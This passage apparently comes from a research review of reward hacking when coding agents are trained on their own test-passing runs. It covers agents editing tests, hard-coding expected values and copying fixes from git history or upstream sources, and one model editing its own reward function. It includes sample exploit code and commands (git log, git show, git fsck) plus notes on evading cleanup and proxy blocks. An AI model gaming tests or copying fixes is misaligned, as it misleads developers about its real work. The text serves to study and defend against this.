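$$(u_H-u_G)\cdot(u_G-u_N) + \varphi\,\lVert u_H-u_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

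The first term is "leakage" from correctness to hacks. It is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours errors over correct responses. This might happen if the model learns to attend more closely to the visible tests, which helps with honest work but helps even more with copying the expected values. The second term is the "hack bias". It is never negative, because accepted errors contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share, and for fixed directions it grows as the errors become more common.

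In the simplest case, the model has one independent parameter for each of the three groups. The condition then reduces to −1 + 2φ > 0, so the share of errors grows only if it is already above one half. Here the model can raise the probability of correct responses directly, and the more common kind of accepted response increases its share. In a neural network, the groups share parameters, so leakage can raise or lower the threshold.

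A model can still improve as errors make up a growing share of its accepted responses, because the total number of accepted responses grows too. The number of correct responses falls only if the shift towards errors outweighs the rise in acceptance. In simulations with a small artificial decision problem, correctness improved throughout when errors initially made up 10% of accepted responses. It improved and then declined when they initially made up 30%, and declined from the start at 50%.

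In the language-model experiment mentioned earlier, where hacks nearly replaced correct answers, the model had to rewrite a sequence of digits. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a hint that was correct only for those two. By design, the SFT stage included as many hacks as correct answers, so we can learn little from the result about how fast rare hacks would spread.

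The same work proves that the training record cannot reveal the problem, because the prompts, responses and verifier results would be identical whether the accepted responses were right or wrong. Someone has to add information about correctness. When an audit revealed the true labels of a random quarter of the accepted responses, and training used those labels to discourage errors, 95.2% of test responses were correct.

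### Expert iteration on hackable tasks

The first experiments used tasks that made hacking easy. In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo over 15 rounds. In each round, the model made five attempts at each of 100 prompts from each of four datasets, then trained on the highest-reward attempt for each prompt. The rewarded behaviour included agreeing with the user's stated opinion. On four other datasets, the model then hacked 2.6 times as often as before, an increase of 1 to 19 percentage points. Its written reasoning also referred more often to how someone would evaluate the answer.

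This is good evidence that repeated filtering can produce a habit that carries over to new tasks. The size of the effect is less certain because the questions were multiple-choice, every training prompt was hackable, and in a separate experiment, fine-tuning on honest answers also increased hacking in most settings.

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4o-mini on a series of tasks with increasingly serious exploits, using one round of expert iteration per task. Only hacks could reach the reward threshold, so every accepted sample was a hack. Even so, two of the three runs with ordinary sampling stalled early because the model produced fewer than ten successful samples, and filtering cannot amplify hacks that the model never produces.

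The model could then see its reward, reflect and try again, up to five times in one context, under the same budget of output tokens. With this method, the trained model edited its own reward function in two of three runs, though very rarely. Even before any fine-tuning, reflection led GPT-4o-mini to falsify a checklist in 2% of runs, an exploit that never appeared in 10,000 single attempts. Coding agents routinely retry after a failed test, so their h may be higher than single attempts suggest.

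Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis With Visual Reinforcement*, studied a setting closer to ordinary code training. CodeLlama-7B wrote short programs to answer questions about images, and the researchers kept each program that produced the right answer as training data. Accuracy improved at first and then fell in later rounds, which they attribute to programs that were right for the wrong reasons. Showing the model a few human-written corrections as examples during sampling stabilised the training loop. The flawed programs were mostly honest mistakes, but the filter rewarded them as it would deliberate test-gaming.

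The fullest 2026 study of repeated self-training in code models is by Song and colleagues. In each round, they selected 5,000 generated programs using filters such as a compile check, quality rules or the model's own judgment, then fine-tuned the model on them. Every version scored lower on the benchmarks at the end than at the start. When the model judged its own programs, acceptance scores rose as correctness fell. None of these filters checked whether a program gave the right output, so the decline doesn't show how a test filter would perform.

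In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tracked error rates through several rounds on school mathematics problems. The error rate measured by the AI verifier stayed near 3%, while the true rate moved between 14% and 32%. They used a single training run and trained the student on a teacher's corrections of rejected answers, not on its own accepted answers. The experiment therefore shows that a loop's own measurements can greatly understate its error rate, but it does not show that accepted errors accumulate.

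As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained a code model on its own test-passing solutions and measured what share of them were hacks in each round. The sharp growth in the hard case is therefore still only a calculation. To test it, researchers would need to hand-check accepted solutions from each round and group them by the original model's pass rate on each problem. Grouping by the current model's pass rate would misclassify hard problems as easy once the model had learned to hack them.

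## Test edits and hard-coding in trajectories kept because the issue was resolved

Developers usually keep a coding agent's trajectory for training if the final patch resolves the issue, so the dataset may include runs where the agent also rewrote an expected value or deleted a failing test. Whether such an edit helped the run get into the dataset depends on how the grader handles the test files.

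### How graders decide that an issue is resolved

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a SWE-bench Verified task as a GitHub issue, a snapshot of the repository and a program that grades the agent's patch. The grader runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the snapshot and must pass after the agent's patch. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing, which catches fixes that break something else.

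Dataset builders sort the tests into these groups by running them twice. Zeng and colleagues first added the maintainers' new tests to the old code and ran the test suite, then added the maintainers' fix and ran the suite again. They labeled tests that failed the first time and passed the second as fail-to-pass, and discarded any task that had none. By their count, SWE-bench Verified tasks average 3 fail-to-pass tests and about 120 pass-to-pass tests.

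As an invented example, suppose an issue reports that `parse_minutes("1h30m")` returns 60 when it should return 90. The tests might look like this:

```python
# Already in the repository: pass-to-pass
def test_minutes():
    assert parse_minutes("45m") == 45

# Added by the maintainers together with their fix: fail-to-pass
def test_hours_and_minutes():
    assert parse_minutes("1h30m") == 90
```

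The agent can read and edit the first test. It never sees the second, because the snapshot dates from before the fix.

*SWE-LEGO* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built some of its tasks synthetically, by inserting a bug into working code and checking which of the repository's existing tests broke. Those became the fail-to-pass tests. The agent can edit these tests, which it has to pass, unless the builder removes them from the agent's copy of the repository.

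### Whether the grader restores the test files

Suppose the agent's fix handles "1h30m" but breaks "45m", and the agent then changes the expected value in `test_minutes` to match the wrong output. A grader that restores the original test file before running it will reject the patch, but one that runs the edited file will accept it.

If the grader restores the tests, a run that edited them counts as resolving the issue only if its other changes pass the original tests. The filter therefore doesn't select for the edit, but the edit stays in the trajectory, and SFT trains the student to reproduce it like any other step. If the grader doesn't restore the tests, the edit can be the reason the run passes, and filtering can make such edits more common in the dataset than in the original runs.

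A hypothetical example shows how much restoring the original tests before grading matters. Suppose an agent tampers with tests in 4% of its runs, mostly when it is stuck, and resolves the issue in 30% of the rest. With restored tests, perhaps 10% of the tampered runs still pass, making up 1.4% of the accepted data. Without restoration, perhaps 90% pass, making up 11%.

Hard-coding in the source code is a different matter, because restoring the tests doesn't undo it. An agent could add this to the parser:

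```python
def parse_minutes(text):
    if text == "1h30m":      # the example from the issue
        return 90
    ...                      # the old, broken code
```

This passes both tests under either kind of grader, even though the agent never saw the new test. Issues often include an example of the failure, and a maintainer may well use the same example in that test.

| What the agent does | Grader restores the test files | Grader runs them as the agent left them |
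|---|---|---|
| Changes an expected value in a graded test | cannot cause the pass, but stays in the data | can cause the pass |
| Adds a new test of its own | has no effect on the pass | normally has no effect on the pass |
| Changes a settings file that controls how the tests run | can cause the pass unless the grader restores this file too | can cause the pass |
| Hard-codes the tested values in the source | can cause the pass | can cause the pass |

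A grader that "restores the tests" might overwrite only the files that the maintainers changed, even though many of the pass-to-pass tests are in other files. Restoring the test files alone may also leave a loophole in Python projects that use pytest, because a `conftest.py` file can change which tests run and how their results are reported.

Wrong source code passes the official tests quite often. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half of SWE-bench Verified and found that roughly one in five "solved" patches from the top 30 agents was incorrect. The paper didn't separate hard-coding from honest mistakes, so this figure doesn't estimate how many patches were hard-coded, but it does show that many hard-coded patches could pass.

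### What a pass filter does to suspicious behaviour

Let b be the fraction of all runs that contain some behaviour, r_b the fraction of those runs that resolve the issue, and r the resolve rate of all runs together. After filtering, the behaviour's share is

$$b' = b\,\frac{r_b}{r}$$

Filtering makes the behaviour more common in the data if the runs containing it resolve more often than average.

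The Qwen Team published the numbers needed for this calculation in *The Verification Horizon*. They used an automated review to label behaviours that could lead to hacks in Qwen-Turbo's runs on training tasks. The formula gives the last column:

| Behaviour | Share of all runs | Resolve rate | Share of resolved runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% | 100% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% | 2.9% |
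| Tampering with the evaluation harness | 8.3% | 41.5% | 5.7% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% | 25.8% |
| Patching with the evaluator in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% | 8.3% |

All four behaviours became less common after filtering, but roughly half of the runs containing them remained. (Runs in which the model looked up the solution or an outside fix, by contrast, were resolved more often than average.) About one in 34 resolved runs still contained test tampering, so a developer could not rely on the pass filter alone to remove it.

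Tampering could still help agents pass, despite these figures. An agent probably tampers more on tasks it finds hard, where its honest resolve rate might be 20%. If tampering raised that rate to 47%, the filter would strongly select for tampering on those tasks, even though the rate would still be below the overall average of 60%. Testing whether tampering causes passes would require comparing runs on the same task or grading the same patches with and without the edits.

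The labels also cover more than confirmed hacks, so the 30% for overfitting to visible tests is probably not a hack rate.

Behaviour that didn't help a trajectory pass can still matter later. A student might learn to edit tests from trajectories whose grader ignored the edits, then enter RLVR in an environment that doesn't restore the original tests, where the edits would start to earn rewards. In Countdown-Code, RLVR amplified rare hacks from the SFT data, although those hacks had already worked for the teacher.

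### Acceptance rules in the open datasets

Most open datasets of agent trajectories use the pass-only filter or something close to it. According to *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and Skywork-SWE keep trajectories whose final result passes a verifier. The paper points out that this filtering gives no information about individual steps. A run with one bad edit among fifty good ones therefore gets the same label as a clean run.

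Three projects describe their rules in enough detail to compare:

| Dataset | Must the run pass the tests? | Rule on test edits | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-SWE | yes, all of them | none in the acceptance rule | 8,209 |
| SWE-Lego | yes for 14,100, no for another 4,000 | removes runs that "cheat" by modifying tests | about 18,100 |
| SWE-ZERO | no, the agent cannot run the code | drops runs that change any file in the maintainers' test patch | 300,000 |
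| SWE-HERO | no | same as SWE-ZERO | 13,200 |

**Skywork-SWE.** Zeng and colleagues started with about 147,000 pull requests, keeping only those that resolved an issue and changed test files. They then checked that the software installed and that the fix made at least one failing test pass, which left 10,169 tasks from 2,531 repositories. Several proprietary models attempted the tasks, with up to 100 rounds of interaction each.

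They applied each run's final patch to the task, ran the repository's test suite, and kept the run if its format was consistent and every test passed. As described, this check would count an edited test in the agent's favour unless the grader overwrote it before running the suite. The student, built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, resolved 38.0% of SWE-bench Verified, and its score was still rising as they added more data. The rising score is good evidence that the student learned useful skills from the trajectories, but it doesn't show what else the student learned from them.

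In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) trained student models in two stages. For the SWE-ZERO stage, the teacher model could read and edit a repository but was not allowed to run code. They generated more than a million trajectories and discarded about 35% of the initial ones because the teacher had tried to run code anyway. They also removed runs that made no changes, reached the step limit, made repeated tool errors or touched a file in the maintainers' test patch. They describe the last rule as a way to prevent shortcuts.

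No run in SWE-ZERO had to pass a test, so selection did not favor test-gaming. The same is true of SWE-HERO, where the teacher could run code but Ludwig and colleagues kept unresolved runs because the dataset was small. So whether a grader would have restored the test files doesn't matter for either dataset.

Dropping the pass requirement lets more failed attempts into the data. In the earlier illustrative problem with a 2% hack rate and a 5% honest solve rate, the pass filter produced a dataset with 27% hacks. With no filter, only 2% of the data would be hacks, but about 93% would be failed attempts. Training on that data would be a poor way to teach a student to solve hard problems, though it may work on tasks that the teacher usually solves. The 32B student resolved 62.2% of SWE-bench Verified after both stages, so unresolved runs in the data didn't prevent a strong result.

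The rule on test files is simple and doesn't require anyone to judge intent, but it doesn't cover changes to other test files or to `conftest.py` unless the maintainers changed them too. It also doesn't cover hard-coding in the source.

### SWE-Lego

Tao and colleagues report the clearest before-and-after result for removing suspicious runs. They collected 32,119 Python tasks, 18,409 from real pull requests and 13,710 synthetic. The teacher was Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Ludwig and colleagues also used. It worked in OpenHands, an open-source program for running coding agents, with up to 100 turns per task.

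They called a run resolved if it passed all the tests without regressions. They then removed low-quality resolved runs, including those that modified tests to cheat, and separately added "semi-resolved" runs, in which the agent found all the right files but failed to fix the bug. They compared students trained on each version of the data:

| Training data | Trajectories | Student's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified |
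|---|---|---|
| All resolved runs | 14,600 | 40.4% |
| Low-quality resolved runs removed | 14,100 | 41.0% |
| Semi-resolved runs added | 18,100 | 42.2% |

Removing about 500 runs, or 3.4% of the resolved ones, raised the score by 0.6 percentage points, or three tasks on a benchmark of 500. A difference this small could easily come from chance, so the result suggests only that the removal did no visible harm. This is useful because a developer might worry about losing data on hard tasks.

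The result provides very little evidence about whether the student stopped cheating. Tao and colleagues don't report how many of the 500 runs had modified tests, how they recognised cheating, or how often either student modified tests. They also don't state whether their grader restored the test files. If it did, the removed edits hadn't affected the grading, but a student could still have imitated them. If it didn't, some of the 500 runs may never have fixed the bug.

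The synthetic tasks deserve the closest look because they contributed nearly two-thirds of the remaining runs (9,100 of 14,110) and their failing tests came from the repository's own test suite. If those tests were in the agent's copy of the repository, the agent could have edited them directly.

Tao and colleagues also caught the teacher reading the repository's version history to find the fix. They removed later commits from real tasks and the whole history from synthetic ones. In a comparison on 100 tasks, this lowered the share of valid trajectories from 31% to 30%, a difference of one task, and raised the average number of turns from 61.8 to 62.5. The comparison measures only the net change in successful runs. The teacher may have copied fixes for bugs it could have solved anyway, so the small drop doesn't show how often it had copied a fix.

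The training method skips the loss on steps that produced tool errors, but this wouldn't exclude test edits, which normally run without a tool error.

### Honest reasons to edit a test

Discarding every run that changes a test file to avoid this problem would be very wasteful with some agents. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 6,728 patches that 18 models wrote for SWE-bench Verified and found that 81.5% edited a test file. Most of these edits probably had nothing to do with cheating, because good engineers add a test when they fix a bug.

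The added tests were often useful. The researchers inserted 1,962 small artificial bugs into patched code and ran different sets of tests on it. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of the bugs, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests. The agents' tests also caught 22.7% of the bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. However, agents wrote most of their tests after the fix, and a test written then may only confirm what the code already does. Few runs showed a test failing before the fix and passing after it.

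Ludwig and colleagues' rule is narrower, but it can also remove legitimate runs, because the file where the maintainers put their new test is often the natural place for the agent to put one. Still, the rule seems to have removed very few SWE-HERO runs. They had about 13,500 tasks with working environments, generated one run per task, and kept 13,200 trajectories. If they attempted all of those tasks, all the filtering rules together removed only about 2% of the runs. The teacher may rarely have edited existing test files under their prompt, which asked it to delete its temporary test files.

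A more precise rule would keep runs whose only test edits are additions, and have a reviewer inspect runs that delete a test, skip it or change an expected value. Changing an expected value can be legitimate, since maintainers do it themselves when a fix changes what the program is supposed to do. Tao and colleagues counted modified tests as well as new ones when they built their real tasks. The reviewer therefore has to check whether the issue calls for the new expected value.

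### Lucky passes

Some resolved runs contain no cheating but still look like poor examples. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenHands runs by eight models on SWE-bench Verified. Its main analysis covered 47 tasks with at least five passing runs each, and classified 122 of the 1,136 passing runs on these tasks (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes".

Their software labels each step of a run as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). It then merges other passing runs on the same task into a graph of known ways to solve it and compares the run with this graph. The quality score is

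$$Q = 0.25\,C + 25\,H + 18\,S + 12\,W + 0.10\,A + 10\,P$$

C is the percentage of the best-matching reference path that the run covers. H measures coherence from 0 to 1 and falls when the agent backtracks or blindly retries. S is the fraction of the reference's stages that appear in the run, and W measures how similar the stage order is. A is the percentage alignment with the reference's individual steps, and P is 1 if the run passed. A passing run that scores below 47 is a "Lucky Pass", and one that scores at least 70 is "Ideal".

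The cutoff of 47 is somewhat arbitrary. Sahoo and colleagues took it from a pilot study in which a threshold of 46.4 best separated passing runs from failing ones, but the pilot's score had different components and weights. Another reasonable cutoff could noticeably change the 10.7% figure.

They also sorted the Lucky Passes into five groups:

| Group | Runs | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | retried and looped until something worked |
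| Incomplete implementation | 41 | made a partial fix that the tests accepted |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | made a quick fix in at most eight steps and never checked it |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | solved the issue in an unusual way |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | kept searching long after it was useful |

Few of these descriptions imply a hack. GPT-4.1 fixed a one-line bug in Django and ran the tests successfully at step 43, then spent another 57 steps looking through directories. Training on this run might teach a student to waste steps, but the fix was real. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed a bug in Pylint by changing different functions from those changed in the reference runs, which lowered its score even though its approach was valid. Excluding only the "divergent but valid" group lowers the rate from 10.7% to 9.4%.

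Incomplete implementations are closer to test-gaming. If the tests miss part of the problem, a partial fix gets the same label as a full one, and some partial fixes may be hard-coded. But the software identifies this group by how much a run overlaps with other passing runs, not by checking the patch with better tests. Sahoo and colleagues also describe Lucky Passes in general as correct patches, which is hard to reconcile with calling 41 of them incomplete.

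Two passing runs on one task from the Requests library reportedly made no edit to the source code. Either the software missed the edits or the tests could pass without a fix. A developer would want to know which, because tests that can pass without a fix would also reward a stub.

A hack can also follow an orderly process. An agent might read the issue, find the right function, hard-code the reported example and run the tests. This run could score well because it moves from exploration to implementation to verification. The score has no component for tampering with tests, and a test edit might even raise it, because the labelling rules allow some edits to count as verification, depending on the context.

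The rate of Lucky Passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1, so the choice of teacher could affect how many weak demonstrations a student sees. However, ten tasks accounted for 63% of the Lucky Passes, and some of the difference between models reflects which tasks they solved. Sahoo and colleagues didn't fine-tune any students on the runs. They propose comparing students trained on high-scoring runs with students trained on an equal number of randomly chosen passing runs, to test whether removing Lucky Passes helps.

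### The student's own test edits

SWE-Lego, Skywork-SWE and SWE-HERO mainly report the student's resolve rate, which is a poor measure of whether the student learned to edit tests. If the benchmark restores the test files, a student that tampers on 4% of the tasks may score the same as one that never does. If the benchmark doesn't restore them, tampering can raise the score. Ludwig and colleagues warn that their students have probably inherited the teacher's systematic errors, but a resolve rate can't identify those errors.

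The Qwen Team's 3.7% figure for test tampering is the closest available, but it comes from one model on its training tasks, not from a comparison of student models trained on different data. The 81.5% figure for test edits of any kind is too broad because it includes useful new tests.

Tao and colleagues measured one kind of cheating by evaluating their student models with and without repository history that could reveal the fix. Their 32B student resolved 57.6% of SWE-bench Verified with that history and 52.6% without it, even though the researchers had cleaned the history in its training tasks.

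The same approach would work for test edits. A developer could save each of the student's final patches and grade it twice, once with the test files as the student left them and once with the originals restored. Patches that pass only with the student's test files would need a closer look, because the edits made them pass. Counting edits that didn't change the grade would still require reading the patches. Comparing students trained on the 14,600 and the 14,100 trajectories would also take more than one pass through SWE-bench Verified, because reliably telling a tampering rate of 4% from one of 2% takes about 1,100 runs per student.

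## Fixes copied from repository history and upstream sources

If an agent submits the maintainers' own fix, the patch is correct and still passes after the original test files are restored. The copying is visible only in the agent's trajectory.

In the invented `parse_minutes` task, finding the fix might take just two commands:

```bash
git log --all --oneline   # lists a later commit, "Support hours in parse_minutes"
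git show 4e1c9a2          # prints the maintainers' fix
```

The agent then makes the same change to the source code, runs the tests and finishes. The maintainers' patch has usually passed the graded tests already, so q, the probability that a hack passes, is close to 1 for a faithful copy.

Stronger tests can raise the share of accepted runs that copy the fix, even while a larger share of the accepted patches is correct. Suppose that 2% of attempts copy the fix and always pass, while 30% of the honest attempts pass. Copies then make up 6.4% of the accepted runs. If better tests reject a fifth of the honest passes because their patches are wrong, the share of copies rises to 7.8%.

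### Where agents find the fix

The container for a training task often holds a full clone of the repository, including commits made after the snapshot that the agent starts from. In *Arctic-SWE*, a project on reinforcement learning for coding agents, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the main branch in their training containers was typically thousands of commits ahead of the checked-out branch. An agent can read those commits without network access.

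A model with network access can also clone the public repository, read the pull request that fixed the bug, or download a later release of the package. If it saw the repository during pretraining, it may be able to write the fix from memory.

### How often agents use these sources

*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), an audit by NVIDIA researchers, measured this on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, and DeepSWE has 113 longer tasks from 91 repositories. Three open-weight models attempted every task three times, with and without network access. The researchers had already removed later commits from the containers. The standard prompt neither allowed nor forbade outside solutions.

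The same three models then served as judges. Each read the full record of a run, including the agent's reasoning, and classified each route as not tried, tried without success, or successful. Success meant that the information had plausibly helped. The final label for each route was the majority verdict.

These results are with network access and the standard prompt. The last column is calculated from the published rates. For example, the value for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on SWE-bench Multilingual is 72.1 divided by 89.6.

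| Benchmark | Model | Runs with an attempt | Runs resolved | Runs resolved with an exploit | Share of resolved runs that used one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.7% | 80.6% | 35.7% | 44% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.7% | 87.7% | 63.9% | 73% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 90.1% | 89.6% | 72.1% | 80% |
| DeepSWE | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.1% | 44.5% | 7.7% | 17% |
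| DeepSWE | GLM-5.3-Flash | 55.5% | 65.5% | 3.2% | 5% |
| DeepSWE | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 74.6% | 62.2% | 3.8% | 6% |

If a developer built a dataset from every resolved Qwen run on SWE-bench Multilingual, about four out of five examples would use an outside or remembered solution.

The pass filter doesn't remove the copying, but it contributes little to it. Copying is common mainly because the agent does it in most runs. Qwen successfully exploited some source in 79.2% of all its runs, and the rate among resolved runs was only slightly higher. By the same arithmetic, runs with a successful exploit resolved the task 91% of the time, compared with 84% for the other runs.

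The much lower shares on DeepSWE reflect failed attempts more than fewer attempts. Qwen tried to reach upstream sources in 60.5% of its DeepSWE runs, not far below the 67.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, but it succeeded in only 6.8% of DeepSWE runs, compared with 63.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual. DeepSWE's creators describe its tasks as original, so most of them presumably have no maintainers' fix online.

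Writing new tasks keeps copied fixes out of a dataset, but not attempts to find them. A pass-only filter keeps a run in which the agent searched for the fix, found nothing and then solved the problem, so a student model trained on that run learns to search too.

Turning off the network had a similar effect. Qwen still attempted an exploit in 91.0% of its runs on SWE-bench Multilingual. Its success with upstream sources fell to zero, while successful use of memory rose from 20.7% to 33.9% of runs. About a third of its resolved runs still counted as using an exploit.

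The verdicts on memory are the least certain because the judges had to rely on the agent's stated reasoning. A model can claim to remember code that it is inventing, or reproduce code without mentioning it. The judges disagreed on up to about a quarter of the successful runs without network access. The memory exploits also don't seem to have raised the scores. Without network access, Qwen resolved 76.9% of the tasks under the standard prompt and 79.0% when told not to use remembered code.

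### Telling the agent to work independently

As the audit's main remedy, Ludwig and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt to write an original solution based only on the current state of the repository. They forbade the agent to consult the upstream project, later commits, package caches or remembered code, even for reference, and warned that any solution that relied on them would be discarded.

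Attempts fell to between 9.4% and 14.2% of runs on SWE-bench Multilingual, and to between 0.9% and 10.3% on DeepSWE. With the network on, Qwen's resolve rate on SWE-bench Multilingual fell from 89.6% to 76.9%, a loss of 12.7 points. Runs with exploits had accounted for 72.1 points of the original score, so Qwen could apparently have solved most of those tasks without copying.

For a dataset builder, the useful quantity is the number of runs that resolve the task without a detected exploit. Subtracting the exploited runs from the resolved ones gives these figures per 100 runs, with network access:

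| Benchmark | Model | Standard prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.9 | 70.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GLM-5.3-Flash | 23.8 | 72.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 17.5 | 71.2 |
| DeepSWE | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.8 | 43.9 |
| DeepSWE | GLM-5.3-Flash | 62.3 | 59.9 |
| DeepSWE | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 58.4 | 59.9 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, a developer using Qwen as a teacher would get about four times as many usable runs by adding the instruction as by using the standard prompt and discarding the flagged runs. On DeepSWE, where copying rarely worked, the instruction made little difference to GLM and Qwen. These results don't show whether a student trained without the instruction would also avoid copying.

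These counts are probably too high, because the judges seem to have missed many exploits under the instruction. Two of the paper's authors checked 400 Qwen runs, covering 100 SWE-bench Multilingual tasks in four settings. Overall, they agreed with the panel on 87.8% of attempts and 82.3% of successes. With the standard prompt and network access, agreement was 95% and 93%. But with the instruction and network access, they found successful exploits in 33 of 100 runs, while the panel found them in only 10.

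The authors favoured tasks whose results differed between settings, so 33% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. They counted 88 successes on the same tasks under the standard prompt, so the instruction still had a large effect. Because they divided the tasks among themselves, the comparison doesn't measure how often two people would agree.

### From 5% to 99% during reinforcement learning

An instruction can keep most copying out of the SFT data, but the student may later train in containers where copying works. When Liu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on a 9-billion-parameter model without removing later commits, the share of runs with a git command reaching past the checked-out commit rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. They estimate that this added 0.30 to mean reward, where solving a task earns 1, and call it the dominant hack on those tasks.

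They applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen models, so any imitation that contributed to the initial 5% must have happened during Qwen's earlier training. This is plausible, since a filter that kept only passing runs would have made solution lookups more common among the Qwen-Turbo runs it kept.

But a model could also have learned this from pretraining text, since programmers often list all the commits in a repository for ordinary reasons. Reinforcement learning could also have contributed, since it had been running for ten steps by the time of the 5% measurement. To separate these causes, researchers could count how often the pretrained model and its post-trained version run these commands before the first reinforcement learning step. They could then fine-tune two students on the same trajectories, but remove the runs that looked past the checked-out commit for one of them.

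A rough calculation suggests that cleaning the SFT data while leaving the fixes in the containers would mostly have delayed the behavior. Going from 5% to 99% multiplies the odds of such a command by about 1,900, or roughly 4% growth per step over 190 steps. At that rate, a model starting at 0.5% would have reached the same level only about 60 steps later. The real growth was probably less steady, though, and a model that starts near zero might never try the command on a task where it earns a reward.

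### Blocking the commands

In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) disabled `git log` and `git show` both while collecting teacher runs and during reinforcement learning. An agent that tried either command during reinforcement learning could continue after receiving a message that the command was not allowed. Their student, built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, resolved 57.8% of SWE-bench Verified after SFT and 61.4% after reinforcement learning, so a model can reach a good score without training on these commands.

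Blocking two commands leaves several gaps. Other git commands can also display a later commit if it is still in the container. Song and colleagues kept network access on so that agents could install packages, which means agents could still copy fixes from upstream sources. Their filters removed failed runs, very long runs and malformed tool calls, but a well-formed request for a forbidden command would not be removed on those grounds. A teacher's blocked attempts could therefore stay in the SFT data, where the student would learn to make them.

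A developer might test such a student by allowing the commands again. If its score didn't rise, it may never have learned to use them, since it never saw either command lead to a fix in training. Or it may have already known how to use them from pretraining but had nothing to find. According to Liu and colleagues, the current SWE-bench Verified images no longer contain later history, so even a student that checked for it on every task would gain nothing there.

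A better test would use containers that include the fix and would count the commands as well as the resolved tasks. Running it with and without a suggestion to look at the history would help separate ability from readiness, as in the djinn experiments.

### What the SWE-bench Pro images leak

SWE-bench Pro suits such a test because its public containers still include later commits. In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) compared these containers with sanitized ones that had the same working files but no later commits or development branches. They ran each model five times on all 731 tasks.

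Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.5% to 50.6% in the sanitized containers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.7 points and GPT-5.4 lost 3.3. The other models' scores did not change beyond noise. When agents were prompted to inspect the git history, the gap between scores in public and sanitized containers grew much larger, to about 17 points for Qwen3.6 27B and 21 for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

The gap can therefore be small under an ordinary prompt even when the opportunity to copy fixes is large. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to use that opportunity without being prompted to, as happened with the 9B model.

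The fall in score also understates how often agents copy. GPT-5.4 displayed the commit containing the fix on 5.3% of tasks but lost only 3.3 points without it, probably because it could solve some of those tasks anyway. Liu and colleagues found a wider gap in a small audit of Qwen3.8-27B. With the history and network open, it resolved 39 of 60 SWE-bench Pro trials and had exploited a leak in 19 of those 39. With both closed, it resolved 30, a drop of 9, which is about half the number of exploited runs. SWE-Lego's comparison of runs with and without the history may understate copying for the same reason.

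In that audit, 17 of the 19 runs took the fixing commit's identifier from the repository's history, and 7 fetched source code over the network (some did both). Liu and colleagues also cite an audit by the code editor company Cursor, which attributed 57% of the hacks to finding the merged pull request online and 9% to the bundled repository history. Blocking only one of these sources could therefore leave most of the copying in place, depending on the model and the setup.

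### Cleaning the containers

Deleting the later commits works better than forbidding commands, because the agent then finds nothing whichever command it uses. Liu and colleagues clean each container in five steps before the agent starts:

1. Detach the checked-out commit from its branch, so that deleting the branch doesn't affect it.
2. Delete every branch, tag and other named reference.
3. Remove the addresses of remote repositories.
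4. Clear the reflog, git's record of where its references used to point.
5. Run git's garbage collection, which deletes commits that nothing refers to any more.

This doesn't interfere with grading, because the maintainers' patch is stored separately in the dataset.

The cleaning can fail without anyone noticing. They let a run continue when a cleaning step fails, so that a slow clean-up doesn't stop training. One earlier run went on for 240 training steps before they noticed the cleaning was missing. They now check that no references or remotes remain.

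Even this check may miss the old commits if only the garbage collection fails. The references are then gone, but the commits are still on disk, where a command such as `git fsck --lost-found` can list them. A stricter check would look up the fixing commit by its identifier and confirm that the container no longer has it.

An agent working in a cleaned repository can still reach the network, so Liu and colleagues also block outbound traffic by default. They enforce the block outside the agent's control because an agent can change its own proxy settings. With the block in place, nine of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks became impossible to grade because their tests need the internet, and a training set built from real repositories will probably lose some tasks in the same way. Allowing access to a package registry is more convenient, but the registry may offer a later release of the project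 the agent is supposed to fix.

Cleaning the containers doesn't remove what the model remembers or stop it from looking for fixes. In the NVIDIA audit, no agent successfully used local history in the cleaned containers in any setting, yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash tried to use it in up to 60.9% of its DeepSWE runs. Cleaning prevents the agent from copying patches from local history, but the developer still has to decide what to do with the runs in which it tried.

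## Filtering with stronger tests

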